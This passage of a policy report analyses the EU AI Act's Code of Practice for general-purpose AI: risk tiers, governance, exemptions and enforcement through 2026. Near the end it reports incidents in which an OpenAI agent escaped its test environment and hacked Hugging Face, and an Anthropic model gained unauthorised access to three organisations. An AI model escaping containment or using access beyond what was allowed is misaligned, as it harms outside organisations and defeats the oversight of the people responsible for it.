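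The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights group, based its objection on the Act itself. Its *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) pointed out that the Act's definition of systemic risk covers harm to fundamental rights and that recital 110 mentions discrimination and privacy. CDT's *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), a joint letter to Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen, protested that the third draft had downgraded fundamental rights and sexual abuse imagery to voluntary measures in an appendix.

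The letter somewhat overstated the change. Abuse imagery had never been on the main list. Under the third draft, companies still had to assess any unlisted risk they could reasonably foresee their models posing, but only if it was specific to the models' high-impact capabilities, as in the Act's definition. This condition is the best argument for a short list, since much weaker models can also discriminate or produce abusive images. But the draft left companies to decide which other risks were foreseeable, and they had little incentive to identify many.

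5Rights Foundation's *Joint letter on behalf of Civil Society participants* (2025) argued that a main list that included loss of control but not these other risks could mislead companies about their models' dangers and their own legal duties. It also said that leaving risks out was contrary to the principles of risk management.

Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available AI models, raised objections too, as rights groups had. In *EU AI Act* (2025), it found some updates in the third draft promising but criticised the chairs for enshrining "two of the most problematic categories of systemic risk" while weakening the transparency requirements. It considered this combination worrying for smaller organisations.

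The length of the list also determined how widely an approach like SaferAI's would apply, because only the four remaining risks required measurable tiers. A company that identified a systemic risk involving discrimination or privacy would still need criteria for accepting it, but those criteria would not have to include a threshold that an outsider could check.

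## The final text of July 2025 and its use since

The final Safety and Security chapter has ten commitments, each divided into more detailed measures. Commitments 3, 4 and 8 cover most of what SaferAI had asked for. The table compares SaferAI's position with the official wording, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces in full.

| Subject | SaferAI's position | Final text |
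|---|---|---|
| Risk tolerance | A stated maximum probability of a harm of given severity | Companies commit to "specifying systemic risk acceptance criteria" of their own |
| Measurable thresholds | Paired thresholds for danger (KRI) and safeguards (KCI) | Tiers must be "measurable" and "defined in terms of model capabilities"; the safeguards for each tier need only a "high-level description" |
| Risk modelling | Step-by-step scenarios for each serious risk | "At least state-of-the-art risk modelling methods" for every systemic risk a company identifies |
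| Risk estimation | Probability and severity, preferably in numbers | Companies "will estimate the probability and severity of harm", in numbers or words |
| Unacceptable risk | Pause development until the safeguards are good enough | Companies "will only proceed" if they determine that the risks are acceptable |
| Governance | Risk owners, a chief risk officer, board oversight and audit | Companies commit to "defining clear responsibilities" at all levels; a chief risk officer is one example |

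The final text came closest to SaferAI's position in its rules on risk analysis. The third draft let companies choose whether to model risks, and allowed them to describe a risk through test results alone. Commitment 3 of the final text requires them to model every systemic risk they identify and estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be. In AI Frontiers, Papadatos called this "a major advancement over current practices".

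The text allows the numerical ranges that Campos favoured but does not require them. An estimate may be a range of probabilities combined with a range of damage in euros, but the chairs also gave as an example the single word "moderate", which specifies neither probability nor severity. Campos doubted that the estimates would appear in the public summaries, though he thought governments would benefit from seeing them.

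The words "state-of-the-art" could make the rule stricter over time. The glossary defines the state of the art as the forefront of research, governance and technology, beyond what companies already accept as best practice. Campos thought the AI Office might require companies to adopt a good new method within eight to twelve months. He named risk modelling and risk estimation as the areas where research could most easily make a difference. SaferAI works on both, so it has an interest in this reading.

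### Companies still choose the limit

The Code differs most from SaferAI's position in Commitment 4. A company defines its own tiers for each systemic risk, including at least one that the model has not reached. It must explain how it uses the tiers and why they keep the risk acceptable, and it must leave a safety margin, as in the third draft.

The chairs extended the tiers to more risks than in the third draft. A company now needs tiers for every systemic risk it identifies, except that it can omit them for risks outside the four that remained on the main list if tiers are unsuitable. But the chairs also narrowed how a company can define a tier. The third draft let it use a probability of harm alone. In the final text every tier must refer to capabilities, and a company "may additionally incorporate" risk estimates, the kind of limit SaferAI preferred.

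The final text also dropped the third draft's duty to make best efforts to use quantitative indicators. Campos nevertheless expected that companies would have to announce in advance, for all their risks, the test score at which they would stop. The text only partly supports this, because the glossary does not define "measurable". A company could argue that a tier is measurable without a score if it describes a task, such as carrying out a certain kind of cyberattack unaided.

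Campos explained risk estimation with the example of a 1% to 10% chance that someone will misuse a model to kill more than a thousand people. A company that makes this estimate has to report it to the AI Office and take it into account. But if the model is below the company's highest tier and the company argues that the remaining risk is acceptable, the Code contains no figure that contradicts this argument. A competitor with the same model and estimate could decide not to release it, and both companies would have followed the procedure.

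The AI Office could still object to an absurdly high tier, which would fail the requirement that tiers be "appropriate". The glossary defines that as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk. But the AI Office would have to argue each case without a number to cite. In AI Frontiers, Papadatos listed company discretion among the Code's gaps.

Campos was more optimistic about timing. He wrote that companies would have to decide in advance which capabilities were unacceptable, "rather than use their discretion around the time of model deployment". Yet Commitment 1 of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* lets a company finalise its Safety and Security Framework as late as two weeks before a release. The company may also revise the framework later, provided it explains the change in a changelog and sends the AI Office the new version within five business days.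 As an example of how a company might use this freedom, Campos said that Anthropic had removed insider threats from its ASL-3 security standard ten days before releasing Claude Opus 4, probably because it was not ready to meet the standard.

The Code would not have allowed that particular change. A signatory's security goal must cover insiders as well as outside attackers who are not working for a state. The glossary describes these outside attackers as roughly equivalent to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. Campos considered this essentially the same as security level 3, the level in SaferAI's example of a KCI threshold. The duty does not apply to a model less capable than one that anyone can already download.

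The rule against proceeding is firmly worded and works much as it did in the third draft. A company may continue developing, selling or using a model only "if the systemic risks stemming from the model are determined to be acceptable". Campos thought this would prevent a practice he saw in Anthropic's policy, which allowed temporary safeguards if the planned ones were not ready. The rule prevents this only if the temporary safeguards leave the risk unacceptable, and the company still judges that for itself.

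### Governance and whistleblowers

Commitment 8 has three parts: "defining clear responsibilities" for systemic risk, "allocating appropriate resources" and "promoting a healthy risk culture". Campos found it the biggest change from existing practice. Companies have to assign responsibility for overseeing risk management, managing the risks, supporting and monitoring that work, and checking that it is adequate. These four responsibilities closely match those in SaferAI's framework.

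Campos said that companies needed an executive responsible for each risk and a committee focused only on risk, but neither is mandatory. Both belong to a model arrangement. A company that adopts it is presumed to comply, but others may choose a different structure if that suits their organisation. Even the model arrangement allows an audit committee to do the oversight.

The Code mentions a chief risk officer once, next to "Vice President, Safety & Security Framework", as an example of who might monitor the company's risk management. Its suggested arrangement keeps the independence that SaferAI wanted from this role, since the person must not also run research or product development. Smaller companies can use a simpler version.

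Campos was most disappointed about whistleblowers. He said that the first three of the four versions had protected them and the last did not. He guessed that a large company had pushed for the change, but said he was not sure and offered no evidence. The final text's examples of a healthy risk culture still include telling workers about the company's whistleblower policy every year and not retaliating against anyone who gives the authorities information about systemic risks. But a company can promote such a culture in other ways.

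So Campos was right that the Code does not make whistleblower protection mandatory. Workers may still have rights under the EU's separate whistleblower directive, which the Code leaves intact. The chairs considered the existing legal protection limited and, in a statement accompanying the final text, asked the AI Office to set up its own reporting channel with anonymous communication. The AI Office has since launched a whistleblower tool, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Such a tool makes reporting easier but does not by itself protect anyone from dismissal.

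### Models that avoid the full process

Papadatos warned that the Code leaves out models that companies use only internally, for instance to do AI research. He considered this a crucial gap because such models are a significant source of loss-of-control risk. He was right about models that never reach the EU market, since the AI Act does not regulate them.

For models that a company does intend to sell, the Code covers more of the company's internal activity than his account suggests. The glossary's definition of "use" includes the company's own use, and the rule against proceeding applies to development as well as release. The company must run lighter tests during development and tell the AI Office how it uses the model to build, oversee or evaluate other models. But it can wait until just before the model goes on sale to complete the full risk assessment, so it could use a powerful model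 internally for months before then.

The rule on "similarly safe or safer" models, which the chairs had worried about in the third draft, is a second route to lighter treatment. Campos used Anthropic's models as an example. If the company shows that Opus, the largest, is safe and applies similar safeguards to the smaller Sonnet and Haiku, it has little more to do for those two.

Under the final text, a company can skip external evaluation and some of the reporting for a new model on three conditions. The company must not foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause the harm. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on tests of general and dangerous capabilities, apart from minor increases that do not materially raise the risk. The company must also know of no other difference that would make the new model materially riskier.

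This is sensible for a smaller version of a model that has passed a full assessment, but harder to defend when the reference is an older model. Any model already on the market when the chairs published the chapter can serve as the reference without having gone through the Code's process, as long as the company has enough information about it and no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. The capability condition limits the harm this can do, because a model clearly more capable than those of July 2025 cannot qualify by comparison with them.

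Papadatos also welcomed the requirements to publish summaries of frameworks and model reports and to let independent evaluators test models, but he didn't mention the exceptions. Companies must publish the summaries only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks", so a company can argue that publication is unnecessary. Companies may also go ahead without independent evaluators if an early search, such as a public call lasting 20 business days, finds nobody qualified. They must then allow for the extra uncertainty when they decide whether the risk is acceptable.

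### What companies have committed to

Signatories give the AI Office their full frameworks, but the public may see only summaries. The best outside evidence of how companies use their discretion is SaferAI's study of twelve published frameworks. The median score was 18%. In the March 2026 version, Stelling and colleagues report that every company scored below 25% on defining a risk tolerance. Many thresholds depended on words such as "severe" or "acceptable", with no measurable condition.

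The results differ sharply between the areas that mattered most to SaferAI. A company that copied the best existing practice on every point would score 75% on governance but only 28% on risk analysis and evaluation, which includes tolerances and thresholds. There was hardly any good practice to copy on risk tolerances. Good governance practices do exist, but most companies have not adopted them. The median score for having an executive risk officer was 0%, and seven companies scored 0% on internal audit.

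xAI shows how a company can use its freedom to rewrite a framework. Its draft contained specific capability thresholds, which it removed from the final version in August 2025. Grok 4, the model it had released in July, exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattacks. Stelling and colleagues also criticise companies that measure risk relative to their competitors, since all of them could then lower their standards together.

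A low score on SaferAI's scale does not show that a company has broken the Code. The study did not match its criteria to the Code's requirements, and only seven of the twelve companies have signed the Safety and Security chapter. The Code does not require a numerical tolerance, so a company could comply fully without one and score badly on that criterion.

The study also assessed the May 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which the company replaced in February 2026. As a signatory to the Code, Anthropic must still keep a framework with measurable tiers and hold back models whose risks it finds unacceptable, whatever its voluntary policy contains. If it relies on that policy as part of its framework for the AI Office, it must also justify the changes there.

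### Signatories and enforcement

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta and the Chinese developer DeepSeek are not on the list. Many signatories are small companies to which the Safety and Security chapter may never apply, since the chairs wrote it assuming that only 5 to 15 providers would have models with systemic risk.

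The AI Office's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, as planned. Shortly before the Code came out, 46 chief executives had asked for a two-year pause on the rules for general-purpose models but did not get one. The EU did delay other parts of the Act. According to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026), rules for certain high-risk AI systems will now apply from December 2027, and those for high-risk systems built into regulated products from August 2028. Models on the market before August 2025 have a separate transition period, according to the law firm WSGR's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

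During the first year, the AI Office received information from companies and held what the European Commission calls technical compliance dialogues. These dialogues remain its preferred tool, but it can now also demand information, examine models, order safeguards, have a model restricted or recalled, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Papadatos doubted that fines would deter companies whose spending already far exceeded their revenue. The power to take a model off the EU market is probably the stronger deterrent.

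The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received them. Mätzler adds that providers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions about their duties under Article 55.

The requests followed several incidents in which AI agents hacked outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises Euronews reporting, describes two of them. An OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three organisations. The two companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office judged them insufficient and demanded more. Legal experts disagree about whether the Act applies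 to these incidents. The gap Papadatos identified would matter here if a model involved was not yet on the market.

In November the Commission asked both companies how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment and safety practices (summarised in Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The last question is relevant to Commitment 4 because a serious incident can undermine a company's argument that a model's risk is acceptable, and the company then has to update its report to the AI Office. Uuk also describes an open letter in which several civil society groups ask the EU to check companies' claims itself, because the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare.

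By 6 December, the Commission was still assessing the replies from OpenAI and Anthropic. Formal investigations of both companies could open that month, according to a Bloomberg report covered in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

In August 2025, Campos made a rough guess that companies would have to fulfil about 75% of the commitments by mid-2026, perhaps more, but said that the AI Office would have to decide. His date was too early for enforcement, because the AI Office could not compel anyone until August 2026. It is hard to check whether companies were fulfilling that share by mid-2026, because the Commission reports that most of the relevant providers have signed the Code and are implementing it, but not how many commitments each one meets. Campos also thought the AI Office might fine Meta, which had refused to sign, within a year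 to eighteen months, but the first companies to face a possible investigation are two that signed.
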